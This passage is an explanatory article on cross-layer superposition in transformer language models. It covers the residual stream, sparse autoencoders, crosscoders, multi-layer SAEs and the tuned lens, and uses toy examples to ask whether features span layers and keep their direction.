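# Cross-layer superposition: whether transformer features span layers, and what that means for defining a feature

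## What does it mean for a feature to be spread over several layers?

Cross-layer superposition is the hypothesis that neurons in several layers of a transformer compute some features together, while also helping to compute other features. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as that a text is in French or that a bracket is still open. Researchers usually search for features in the activations of a single layer, which are the numbers the layer produces on a given input. If the hypothesis is right, such a search will find only part of a feature that spans several layers, or miss it altogether.

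The question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. They also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network, which is a good reason to include "and uses" in the definition above.

A feature can also appear at several layers simply because an early layer computed it once and later layers passed it on. Telling this case apart from the others takes a little linear algebra and an understanding of what travels between layers.

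### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest GPT-2 model the list has 768 entries. Every layer then does two things to it. The attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately through a row of neurons. Neither of them replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on, so that at any one token position

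state after layer ℓ = starting vector + attention outputs of layers 1 to ℓ + MLP outputs of layers 1 to ℓ.

This running sum is the residual stream. In the standard design, components communicate across layers and positions only through this stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. A neuron in layer 1 can therefore affect a neuron in layer 3 only through what layer 1 adds to the stream.

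Whatever layer 1 adds therefore stays in the sum at every later layer, unless some component cancels it by adding the opposite. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reviews the hypothesis that some components do "memory management" by removing stored information. It cites evidence from a small transformer in which several attention heads erase what a first-layer head wrote.

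The parts of a sum also can't be recovered from the total alone, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject. If the stream holds 1.0 of something after layer 3, one layer may have written all of it, or three layers may have each written a share.

### Features as directions

Most work in the field assumes that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. For example, there is a direction for French, and the further the activation vector extends along it, the more strongly the model represents the text as French. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, Chris Olah describes two core properties of this idea: features present together combine by addition, and a feature grows more intense as its vector grows longer. He leaves open whether a feature must be one-dimensional. Because a feature's intensity depends on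 its vector's length, several layers can each contribute part of its strength.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and language models seem to have far more features than that. The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions or neurons by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small trained networks do this when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. The overlap causes interference, because reading along one direction also picks up a little of every active feature whose direction overlaps with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the smallest case, two features stored in a single dimension. One feature can use the positive half of the line and the other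 the negative half. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes representational superposition from computational superposition. In representational superposition, the model has already computed the features and compresses them into the residual stream for later use. In computational superposition, a limited number of neurons computes a larger number of features, so on average each neuron takes part in computing many of them. Computational superposition is harder to analyse and less well understood. Cross-layer superposition, in the strict sense, is computational superposition in which the neurons are spread across more than one MLP.

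The usual tool for pulling overlapping features apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their SAE has two steps. For an activation vector x, each learned unit, or latent, computes

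fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and eᵢ is the encoder vector, the direction along which the latent reads. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where dᵢ is the decoder vector, the direction that latent i contributes. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The largest dictionary in that study had about 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the 34 million never fired at all in a sample of ten million tokens, so the size of a dictionary is a poor guide to the number of features. A latent is a product of the SAE's own training, and whether it corresponds to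 anything the model uses is a separate question.

All of this happened at one point in the residual stream, halfway through the model. Researchers often judge whether a latent found there is "the same" as one found ten layers later by the cosine similarity of their two decoder vectors. This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

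A cosine similarity is hard to interpret without knowing its chance level. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.036 for d = 768. At that width, a cosine of 0.28 is nearly eight standard deviations above chance, so the two vectors are almost certainly related. But they are still mostly different, because only about 8 per cent of one unit vector's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the other.

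A baseline of 0.036 is too low for cosines between whole activation vectors, as opposed to the directions of single features. The residual stream is anisotropic, meaning that the states of randomly chosen tokens tend to point the same way, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* explains. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) subtracted each layer's average activation before taking cosines between layers, which removes this kind of shared component.

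### Four situations in a three-layer model

Suppose a toy residual stream has two dimensions and three layers, and the feature is again "this text is in French". When the text is in French, some part of the stream after each layer represents French.

In the simplest case, called persistence, layer 1 writes (1, 0) and the other two layers don't change it, so the French part of the stream is (1, 0) at every layer. Persistence is a problem when training a separate SAE on each layer, because each SAE has to learn the same feature. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical example with two features that last for five layers and a third, computed from them, that lasts for three. Separate SAEs would need thirteen latents for those three features, and many of the arrows in a causal diagram would only show a feature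 causing itself one layer later.

With drift, the stream holds (1, 0) after layer 1, (0.8, 0.6) after layer 2 and (0.28, 0.96) after layer 3. The length is 1 each time and the content is French throughout, but the direction turns by about 37 degrees per layer. The directions at neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.8, and those at the first and last layers have a cosine of 0.28. Layers can only add to the stream, so to turn the direction, layer 2 has to write (−0.2, 0.6) and layer 3 has to write (−0.52, 0.36). Each write partly cancels the old direction while building up the new one. A detector fixed on (1, 0) would read 1, then 0.8, then 0.28, and a researcher relying on it would conclude that the feature was fading.

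In joint computation, three MLPs each detect some of the evidence for French and write 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 along (1, 0). The stream holds (0.3, 0) after the first write, (0.6, 0) after the second and (1, 0) after the third, which is the value it held from the start under persistence. Joint computation is cross-layer superposition when the neurons that write these values also serve other features. If each of the three layers had one neuron dedicated to French, there would be joint computation without superposition.

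In direction reuse, the same direction represents different things at different layers. For example, the vector (1, 0) might stand for French after layer 1, for computer code after layer 2 and for dates after layer 3. Anyone who compares only directions will find a perfect match and may wrongly conclude that a single feature spans the model. Reuse requires some component to clear the direction before a later layer writes new content to it. Otherwise, the French component would still be in the sum when layer 3 writes its dates, and later components could not separate the two. The evidence for erasure mentioned earlier makes this clearing plausible.

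The table shows what each situation predicts. The extra row covers amplification. In that case, only layer 1 detects French and writes 0.3, and the later layers strengthen whatever is already there along that direction.

| Situation | Direction from layer to layer | Norm (length) after layers 1, 2, 3 | Firing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Constant, cosine 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Same inputs at every layer |
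| Drift | Turning, cosine 0.8 between neighbours and 0.28 between the ends | 1, 1, 1 | Same inputs at every layer |
| Joint computation | Constant, cosine 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 1 | Same inputs, weakly at first |
| Persistence with amplification | Constant, cosine 1 | 0.3, 0.6, 1 | Same inputs, weakly at first |
| Direction reuse | Constant, cosine 1 | 1, 1, 1 | Different inputs at different layers |

The rows for joint computation and for amplification agree in every column, so comparing directions, norms and firing patterns cannot distinguish the two. Looking at what each MLP writes, instead of at the running total, rules out plain persistence, in which the MLPs write 1, 0 and 0. In both of the other cases they write 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. These cases differ in what layers 2 and 3 respond to, which a researcher could test by deleting layer 1's contribution before layer 2 can read it. If the layers work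 in parallel, layers 2 and 3 still write their shares and the stream ends at 0.7. If layers 2 and 3 only amplify, there is no signal for them to amplify and the stream ends at 0. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with real data. They found features that build up gradually over many layers, and noted that this fits cross-layer superposition and fits equally well with one layer producing a feature that the next amplifies. They thought that deciding between the two would take further research, ideally an analysis of the circuits involved.

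A feature's norms across layers can also mislead. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reviews work that found that the norm of the whole residual stream grows exponentially with depth in several language models. In the standard design, each component rescales the stream to a common size before reading it, so a later layer receives the feature as a share of the total. Suppose the stream's norm doubles at every layer. A French component that stays at exactly 1 then counts for half as much at layer 2 as at layer 1, and a quarter as much at layer 3. Measured relative to the stream, a persistent feature that no layer touches will seem to decay, and if a feature seems to hold steady, some layers must be adding to it. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations separately when they trained a single dictionary on all layers at once, so the norms they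 report are relative in this sense.

These situations can occur together. Suppose layer 1 writes (0.3, 0) for French and layer 2 adds (0, 0.4) for the same property. The stream's French component changes from (0.3, 0) to (0.3, 0.4), so its direction changes from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), and the cosine between the two directions is 0.6. This is joint computation because both layers contribute to the component, and it is also drift because the component's direction changes.

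### Where the term comes from

Templeton and colleagues introduced the term "cross-layer superposition" in May 2024, while explaining why they trained their SAEs on the residual stream. The residual stream is smaller than the MLP layer, and using it should in theory lessen the problem. In the paper's limitations section, they wrote that they believed many features in large models are "smeared" across layers, since training puts little pressure on features to be in a particular layer. They did not measure how common this is.

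The same passage explains why the residual stream is only a partial remedy. The stream sums the contributions of earlier layers, so one SAE can pick them up together. In the toy model, an SAE trained on the stream after layer 2 finds French at a strength of 0.6, the combined contribution of layers 1 and 2, but misses the 0.4 added later. Templeton and colleagues concluded that features partly represented by later layers would remain impossible to interpret properly. They expected the problem to be worse for methods that try to explain an individual MLP. In the toy model, such a method would find a contribution of 0.3 with no indication that it is part of a larger feature.

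Two months later, Olah wrote in "The Next Five Hurdles", part of Anthropic's July 2024 notes, that a year earlier he would have called ordinary superposition the most important open problem in the field. Sparse autoencoders had since made good progress on it. He listed cross-layer superposition as one of the five remaining obstacles, and his argument starts from the depth of modern models.

Other researchers then used the term more broadly. Lawson and colleagues, citing both Olah and the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, describe the idea as the belief that models may encode meaningful concepts "by simultaneous activations in multiple layers". This description is too broad, because it also covers persistent and drifting features, which are active in many layers at once. The residual stream keeps whatever a layer writes to it unless something cancels it, so the broad claim nearly follows from the architecture,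 and evidence for it doesn't show whether several layers compute a feature together. The original wording leaves some room for this broader reading, since it describes layers as "implementing" features in one sentence and "representing" them in another.

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues used "cross-layer superposition" only for features that several layers represent jointly, with some of the layers' activity running in parallel. They treated the persistence of a feature across layers as a separate motivation for their method, the crosscoder, whose latents are shared between layers. They called a change in a feature's direction "feature drift." Shi and colleagues also distinguish features that persist from features that several layers form together.

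Shi and colleagues also found no published bound on how many features can be distributed over several layers. At a single layer, "more features than dimensions" is a precise statement because the layer has a known width, and there are theorems about how many features a given width can hold. For features distributed over several layers, the number of dimensions is undefined until someone specifies the joint representation.

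## Why might training spread one feature over several layers?

Olah expects cross-layer superposition because modern models have many more layers than most of their computations need. In the July 2024 notes from Anthropic, he considers a model with 100 layers in which most circuits take fewer than ten steps. A circuit is a chain of computations that builds some features out of others, and two of its steps have to happen in different layers only if one uses the result of the other. With so many spare layers, it makes almost no difference to the output whether a given step happens in layer 40 or layer 41. Gradient descent, which trains the model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error, therefore puts little pressure on the model to complete the step within a single layer.

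Even if every step of a circuit had to fit inside a single layer, there would be about 17 trillion ways to place ten steps, in order, in 100 layers. In a ten-layer model, the same circuit has only one placement, and each step has to finish in its own layer. Lindsey and colleagues call a split across layers "quite natural" when a model has more layers than the circuit has steps.

Olah offered this only as an informal expectation, but we can use a little algebra to check its central claim, that neighbouring layers are nearly interchangeable.

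### Two layers as almost parallel branches

Take two MLPs, one after the other, and ignore attention and the rescaling of the stream. Let x be the residual stream before them, f the function that the first MLP computes and g the function that the second computes. Each adds its output to the stream, so the result is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)).

If the two MLPs sat side by side and both read x, the result would be

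x + f(x) + g(x).

The two expressions differ only by g(x + f(x)) − g(x), which is the earlier layer's entire influence on the later one. When this difference is small, the two layers behave like a single layer with twice as many neurons. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two layers as "almost parallel branches" in a graph, with one extra edge from the earlier to the later. They compare this to networks with actual parallel branches, where researchers already train one dictionary on several branches together.

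How small the difference is depends on what the second layer reads. A neuron in the second MLP with input weights w and bias b computes

ReLU(w · x + w · f(x) + b),

so the first layer affects it only through w · f(x). If the first layer writes in directions perpendicular to w, this term is zero. If the directions are unrelated, the term is usually small, because random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The term becomes large when training has aligned w with something the first layer writes, which is what happens when the second layer carries out the next step of a circuit.

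The same term determines how differently training treats the two layers. Suppose a neuron has activation a and adds a times its output vector u to the stream. Let G be the gradient of the error with respect to the stream after both layers. The gradient for u is aG if the neuron is in the second layer and a(G + JᵀG) if it is in the first, where J is the matrix of derivatives of g. The extra part, JᵀG, comes from the neuron's effect on the second MLP. If that effect is negligible, the neuron gets the same update in either layer.

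Now suppose that both layers contain a neuron that detects French, and that the two neurons write amounts p and q along the same direction. The error depends only on the sum p + q, which should be 1. Training starts from p = 0.05 and q = 0.02. If only the output weights change, every update adds the same amount to p and q, so their difference stays at 0.03 and they end at 0.515 and 0.485. If the input weights train too, the stronger neuron grows faster. In the simplest case, where each neuron's input and output weights start out equal in size, the ratio of p to q stays at 5 to 2 and they end at about 0.71 and 0.29. Either way, both layers end up writing part of the feature. But real training doesn't start with matching detectors in neighbouring layers, and a layer that starts with a much better detector may end up writing nearly all of the feature.

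Attention limits how far apart two interchangeable layers can be. Lawson and colleagues point out that the information at a token position may differ substantially between layers, because attention adds information from other tokens. Early layers probably represent mainly the token and its position, while later layers represent more of the surrounding context. A neuron that detects something about the context would be useless in a layer before the attention head that brings in that information. The argument from depth is therefore much stronger for layers 40 and 41 than for layers 2 and 80.

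### An AND network spread over six layers

A network built by hand shows what a computation spread in this way would look like. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) constructed a single MLP that takes many on/off inputs, only a few of which are on at once, and uses shared neurons to compute approximately whether both inputs in each pair are on (their logical AND). For m inputs, the number of neurons it needs grows roughly as m to the power 2/3, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 times as many inputs, there are about a million times as many pairs, but the network needs only about 100 times as many neurons.

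A small network in the same spirit has 100 inputs, which make 4,950 pairs, and 1,320 neurons. Each neuron reads ten inputs chosen at random and computes

ReLU(number of its inputs that are on − 1).

A neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its inputs is on, and 1 if two are on. A neuron with ten inputs covers 45 pairs, so on average twelve neurons cover each pair. Averaging the outputs of the twelve neurons that read both A and B shows whether both inputs are on.

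If A and B are the only inputs that are on, all twelve neurons output 1 and their average is 1. If only A is on, all twelve output 0. If A is on together with some other input C, but B is off, any of the twelve neurons that also reads C outputs 1 by mistake. On average about one of the twelve does, so the result is about 0.08 instead of 0. The scheme works because few inputs are on at once, which keeps these errors rare.

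So far all the neurons are in one MLP. To spread them over six layers, we can reserve one part of the residual stream for the 100 inputs and a perpendicular part for the 4,950 outputs, so that every neuron reads only from the input part and writes only to the output part. We can then assign the neurons at random to the six layers' MLPs, 220 to each. No neuron reads what another has written, so w · f(x) is exactly zero throughout. Together, the six layers compute exactly what the single MLP computed, however the neurons are assigned.

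Suppose the pair A and B has twelve neurons, two in each of six layers. When both inputs are on, each layer adds 2/12 to the pair's output in the stream, so the output is 0.5 after three layers and reaches 1 only after the sixth. No single MLP contains the full answer, so a researcher who wanted to read it directly from the neurons would have to combine neurons from all six layers.

After layer 3, the outputs in the stream are at half strength and less reliable than the finished ones. The lower strength alone would not be a problem for an SAE trained there, because it could learn the same directions with smaller activations. But suppose the neuron that responds falsely to A and C is in layer 1. After that layer, the false reading of 0.08 is half as large as the 0.17 that a true pair produces. It is a sixth as large after three layers, and a twelfth only after all six.

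Because the neurons are dealt to layers at random, most pairs won't have exactly two in each layer. The number of a pair's neurons in the first three layers averages six, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so some outputs will be a third complete at that point and others two thirds. An SAE at layer 3 would have to reconstruct a mixture of true and false signals at different stages of completion, and its latents might not correspond cleanly to any of the ANDs.

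Longer computations can be scattered in a similar way. A large network can contain many small ones that share its neurons, provided that only a few of them are active on any input, and the parts of each small network can lie in many layers. Noise is a more serious obstacle here than in the AND network, which computes in only one step, because each step uses the imperfect results of the step before. In an early version of this construction, the errors grew too large over several layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* fixes this by changing the construction, and explains that computing in superposition over several layers produces more noise than storing features does. This noise limits the amount and type of computation a network can fit.

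### Is superposition a property of layers at all?

One objection to cross-layer superposition is that superposition is a property of a representation space with more feature directions than dimensions, not of the neurons in a particular layer. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how many layers a case of superposition spans, and it is unclear what experimental result would show that it spans more than one.

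The AND network is a good reply to the first part. Each of its 4,950 outputs can have its own dimension of the stream, so the outputs needn't overlap there. Only the neurons are shared, and each is used for 45 pairs. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* distinguishes this kind of superposition, in computation, from superposition in storage. The paper also mentions preliminary findings that attention heads share work and together implement more skip-trigrams than would seem possible. (A skip-trigram is a rule that predicts the next token from the current token and one earlier token.) If dividing the AND network's MLP among six layers doesn't change what the network computes, it would be arbitrary to say that the superposition disappears when the neurons move.

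The most convincing evidence from a real network would be a circuit whose sparsely coded variables or operations nobody can localise to a single MLP. In the AND network, a researcher could look for this by deleting one layer's MLP. If each pair's neurons were all in one layer, the deletion would remove about a sixth of the ANDs and leave the rest intact. If the neurons were spread at random, it would weaken the typical AND by about a sixth and remove almost none. This test is easy only because the correct outputs are known in advance. In a trained language model, a researcher would first have to identify the features, using tools that may fail on exactly the features that span layers, so the objection has a point about the difficulty of the experiment, even though it is wrong about the concept.

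### From a possible network to a trained one

The AND network proves that a transformer's MLPs could compute features jointly across layers. It doesn't prove that trained models do, since its neurons are spread across layers by design. Olah's argument removes a reason to expect single-layer features, but it doesn't give a strong reason to expect features that span layers. If neighbouring layers really are interchangeable, a model loses nothing either by spreading a step across them or by keeping it in one.

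There is even some pressure to finish computing a feature quickly, because a later step that uses the AND of A and B must either come after layer 6 or use a partial, noisier value. This delay matters little for a three-step circuit in a 100-layer model. It matters more for the longest circuits, which are likely to include some of the most interesting ones.

Training may also find solutions that nobody designed. Networks trained on the AND task, such as those in *Compressed Computation* (2025) and *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND*, learned dense circuits in which every neuron contributes to every output.

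A theoretical limit on how many features a model can distribute over its layers could help, but Shi and colleagues could not find one in the literature. More is known about computation in superposition when cross-layer features are set aside. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit prove lower bounds on the number of neurons and parameters that a network needs to compute a set of features in superposition. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the result, for certain families of sparse logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

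Such a result is hard to extend to features that span layers, because it isn't clear what to count. The AND network computes 22.5 features per neuron if we count one layer's 220 neurons, and 3.75 if we count all 1,320. It has exactly one feature per dimension of the output part of the stream, so by that measure there is no superposition. Counting all 1,320 neurons makes sense for this network, because its six layers never use each other's outputs and so amount to one wide layer. In a real transformer, later layers do use the outputs of earlier ones. This lets the model compute things that a single wide layer of the same total size could not, which might raise the limit, but it also passes errors from layer to layer, which might lower it. Until someone works out how these effects balance, we can't tell from theory whether a 100-layer model can hold a few such features or millions.

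## Does a feature keep the same direction as it passes through the model?

If features persist, one set of directions should describe every layer of the model. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, tried this on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. They reasoned that each layer adds to what the layers below have written, so the same directions should keep turning up. They pooled the activations from all the layers and learned a single dictionary for them, approximating each activation x as

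x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where the directions φ are the same at every layer and the coefficients α are mostly zero and never negative.

Yun and colleagues averaged each direction's 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer to find out where in the model it matters. These averages change smoothly with depth. Some peak early and then decline. Yun and colleagues took this to mean that the model carries an early feature to the end, but with a shrinking weight as more features join it. Other averages build up slowly and peak late. One direction came to represent "left" in the sense of leaving. At layer 0 it responded to every sense of the word, and by layer 4 its coefficient alone could pick out the verb about as accurately as a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Brackets and numbers were enough to trigger another direction at layers 4 and 6, but at layer 8 it responded to unit conversions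 such as "56 inches (140 cm)".

The smooth curves are weaker evidence of persistence than they look, because the 1,000 largest coefficients at layer 2 can come from different tokens than the 1,000 largest at layer 6. A direction's curve could be just as smooth if the direction were active at only one layer for any given token, and that layer varied between tokens.

### One autoencoder for all layers

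Lawson and colleagues looked at single tokens as well as averages. Their multi-layer SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder that treats each layer's activation as a separate training example. Pythia-70m has six layers, so each token supplies six examples. For each example, the encoder keeps the 32 highest latents and sets the rest to zero. Up to 192 different latents can therefore be active for a token across the six layers. If every feature persisted from the first layer to the last, the same 32 latents could be active at every layer.

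An alternative is to join a token's activations at all layers into one long vector, as crosscoders do. Lawson and colleagues began that way but gave it up because each latent then has a single value for all layers, which makes it impossible to tell at which layers the latent switches on or off.

They trained mainly on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and checked the results on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The dictionaries had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. The dictionaries left 8 to 11 per cent of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, 9 per cent in GPT-2 small, 21 per cent in Gemma and 30 per cent in Llama. On the three smallest Pythia models, separate SAEs for each layer left a comparable share unexplained.

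The reconstructions still lose information the model uses. Substituting them for the real activations at one layer raised the Pythia models' cross-entropy, the usual measure of prediction error, by 0.40 to 0.57. If cross-entropy was computed with natural logarithms, as is standard, the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about a third or more. So a feature may still be present in the activations after its latent stops activating.

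Residual stream activations change gradually from layer to layer. The cosine similarity between adjacent layers' activations is higher in larger models, so each layer changes the stream proportionally less. Lawson and colleagues therefore expected latents to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones. Over ten million tokens, most latents were active at several layers. But on a single prompt, most were active at only one layer, which could differ from token to token.

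They measured this by the variance of the layer number for one latent and one token, weighting each layer by its share of the latent's total activation on that token. A latent active only at layer 3 has a variance of 0, and one equally active at all six layers has a variance of 2.9. If a latent fires only at layer 2 for half of its tokens and only at layer 5 for the other half, its variance is 0 for each token but 2.25 when the tokens are pooled.

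Real latents look much like this last case. Pooled over tokens, a latent's variance was 54 to 88 per cent of the total variance over all latents. For a single token, its variance was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the pooled figure. The paper's abstract gives the gap as about two orders of magnitude, which fits the 1 per cent figure, but at 10 per cent the gap is one order.

In a deep model, a latent can stay active for more than one layer even when the ratio is small. Suppose a 24-layer model's activity is spread evenly over its layers and a latent's pooled variance is 80 per cent of the total. A ratio of 1 per cent then corresponds to a latent that stays active for two or three consecutive layers, and a ratio of 10 per cent to about seven. These are averages, which a few long-lived latents can raise, so most latents could still be active at only one layer.

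### Why would a latent switch off so soon?

Fast drift doesn't explain the large pooled variance if a feature's direction follows the same path every time. If the direction for French turns at every layer, a latent with a fixed direction will match it only briefly, and another latent will match it at the next layer. With the same path every time, each of these latents should always fire at the same layer, which would make the pooled variance small too.

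| Explanation | Layers where a latent is active for one token | Layers where it is active over many tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Many | Many |
| Drift along the same path every time | Few | The same few |
| Direction reuse | Few | Many |
| Short-lived features that form at different depths | Few | Many |
| Weak features losing their place among the top 32 | Few | Many |
| Observed by Lawson and colleagues | Few | Many |

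Lawson and colleagues also checked whether the dictionary contained several copies of each latent pointing in slightly different directions, as slow drift would produce. They compared the cosines between its decoder vectors with those between random vectors and those in a set of deliberately noisy copies. The dictionary's cosines were only slightly higher than the random ones and showed no second peak like the one the copies produced. This makes large numbers of near-copies unlikely, but it can't rule out drift so fast that successive latents are almost perpendicular.

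A concept may also form at different depths on different inputs. The model might work out the meaning of "left" from the surrounding words in an early layer for one sentence, but only after several attention layers for another. This would explain why the starting layer varies, but not why the latent later switches off. That must have another cause, such as erasure of the concept, a change in its direction, or competition from other latents.

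Competition between latents must account for some of it, because the SAE keeps exactly 32 per layer. A feature that ranks 30th at one layer can rank 34th at the next, and so be dropped, without having changed. When Lawson and colleagues varied this number between 16 and 512, latents spread over more layers as it rose, at least up to a point. But they measured this spread over many tokens together, so we can't tell whether a latent stays active across more layers for any one token.

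As the residual stream grows, this competition gets harder for old features. In GPT-2 XL, the stream's norm grows by about 4.5 per cent per layer, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers. Lawson and colleagues confirmed that the norm grows in their models too. Their SAE rescales each activation, so a feature of constant length loses some of its share at every layer, but at GPT-2 XL's rate it takes about 16 layers to lose half. Such a gradual loss could push out a latent near the bottom of the top 32, but it could not make a strong one vanish after a single layer.

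Direction reuse and short-lived features fit the observed pattern best, but the variance cannot distinguish between them. A researcher would have to read the texts that activate a latent at each layer and judge whether they share the same property across layers. Even then, the answer can be unclear. Brackets and numbers are parts of a unit conversion, so the unit-conversion direction in BERT might represent one feature that is still forming or two related features that share a direction.

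### Correcting for drift with the tuned lens

If drift turns all the features at a layer in the same way, it should be possible to turn them back. One way to try is with the tuned lens, which Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) developed for a different purpose in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

They wanted to know what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. An earlier technique, the logit lens, takes the activation at that layer and applies the model's final step, which turns the last layer's activation into scores for the next token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. One possible reason is that the middle layers represent the same information along different directions from the last. The tuned lens therefore first applies a learned map to the activation h at layer ℓ,

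h′ = A_ℓ h + b_ℓ,

where A_ℓ is a matrix and b_ℓ a vector. Training leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only the map, so that the prediction from h′ comes as close as possible to the model's actual final prediction.

In the earlier toy model with drift, an ideal map would rotate the first layer's activations by 74 degrees and the second layer's by 37. The French feature would then point along (0.28, 0.96) at every layer, so one latent could represent it throughout.

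Belrose and colleagues also found more direct signs of drift. They compared the covariance matrices of Pythia 12B's activations at different layers. After they removed two unusually large dimensions, the similarity between matrices fell smoothly as the layers grew further apart. But new features would also change the covariance, even if every old feature kept its direction. They also found that a map trained on one layer usually performs only modestly worse on nearby layers, so the coordinates that matter for predicting the next token do not rotate sharply at every layer. This makes it hard to explain single-layer latents by a rotation of the whole space.

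Lawson and colleagues then passed the activations of the three smallest Pythia models through ready-made tuned lenses before training their SAEs, expecting latents to be active at more layers. On single prompts, activity spread modestly across more layers, but the pooled variance fell to between 37 and 41 per cent of the total. Both changes narrow the gap between single tokens and the pool. Part of the narrowing may be arithmetic, because the single-token ratio has the pooled variance as its denominator and rises automatically when that variance falls. Latents were still active at few layers for each token but at many layers across tokens.

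The effect on accuracy varied by model. The damage to the model's predictions fell from 0.57 to 0.27 for Pythia-70m but rose from 0.41 to 0.83 for Pythia-410m. For Pythia-160m, the reconstructed activations gave slightly better predictions than the originals, which is odd because the method is only supposed to change coordinates and then change them back.

This experiment is good evidence against a shared rotation as the main explanation. It is weaker evidence against drift in general, because one matrix per layer cannot rotate every feature by a different amount when there are more features than dimensions. The maps are also trained only on the next-token prediction, so training does little to align a fact in the stream that will matter ten tokens later. A map that predicts the final output well may also have learned to reproduce some of what the later layers compute, instead of only translating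 what is already in the stream.

### Following a known concept through the layers

Another approach is to choose the concept in advance and estimate its direction separately at each layer. This is usually done by taking the average activation on texts that express the concept and subtracting the average on texts that don't. This avoids having to interpret latents or limit how many can be active.

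In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for risk-taking in this way, with some variations, in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wanted the directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the stream to change how a model behaves. In all four models, the absolute cosine between a direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and eight layers away it was close to chance. The direction for an individual concept can evidently change much faster across layers than we would expect from how easily tuned lenses transfer between neighbouring layers.

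One of their directions was far more stable: its cosine similarity between layers 14 to 16 apart was still 0.4 to 0.5. They built it by having the model write responses in a risk-seeking character and averaging the activations, whereas they took most of the others from the last token of a prompt. Averaging over many tokens might cancel whatever is specific to one position, though they did not test this explanation. The exception shows that the architecture doesn't force every direction to turn as much as the others did.

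Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, tested 17 concepts, such as negation and sarcasm, in 29 models. For each concept, he took about 250 pairs of sentences and computed the direction at every layer as the difference between the average activations for the two sides of the pairs. He then divided each model's depth into zones, each around a peak in the separation between the two sides. The cosine similarity between a concept's directions at the first and last layers of a zone averaged only 0.285.

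Noise in the estimates is unlikely to explain a figure this low. When Henry split the sentence pairs in half and estimated each direction once from each half at the same layer, the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. But he checked this at the layer where the concept separates best, and estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine was only 0.760 even at the best layer, so reliable estimates of that model's directions would require many more sentences.

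The zones are a more serious problem. Wider zones give lower cosines, so the average depends partly on where the method sets the zone boundaries. A zone may also start before the model has formed the concept, in which case the low cosine reflects the concept forming rather than an existing feature changing direction. The largest change in direction between two adjacent layers hardly depends on the zone's width, and it was substantial, with an average cosine of about 0.62.

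Henry also describes the direction as settling at the end of its zone, but his data support this much less well. In the 598 cases where another layer follows the zone, the direction at the end of the zone had an average cosine of 0.828 with the direction at the next layer. If the direction kept turning by that much, independently at each layer, the cosine would fall to about 0.22 after eight layers. He did not measure whether the direction lasts to the output. In an earlier comparison, removing the concept at the layers just past each zone worked better than removing it at a control layer in 94.5 per cent of cases. When he matched the two conditions for depth and number of layers, this fell to 53.3 per cent, close to chance, and he withdrew the claim. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that concept directions change with depth, but not that they reach a stable final form.

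### Turning by addition

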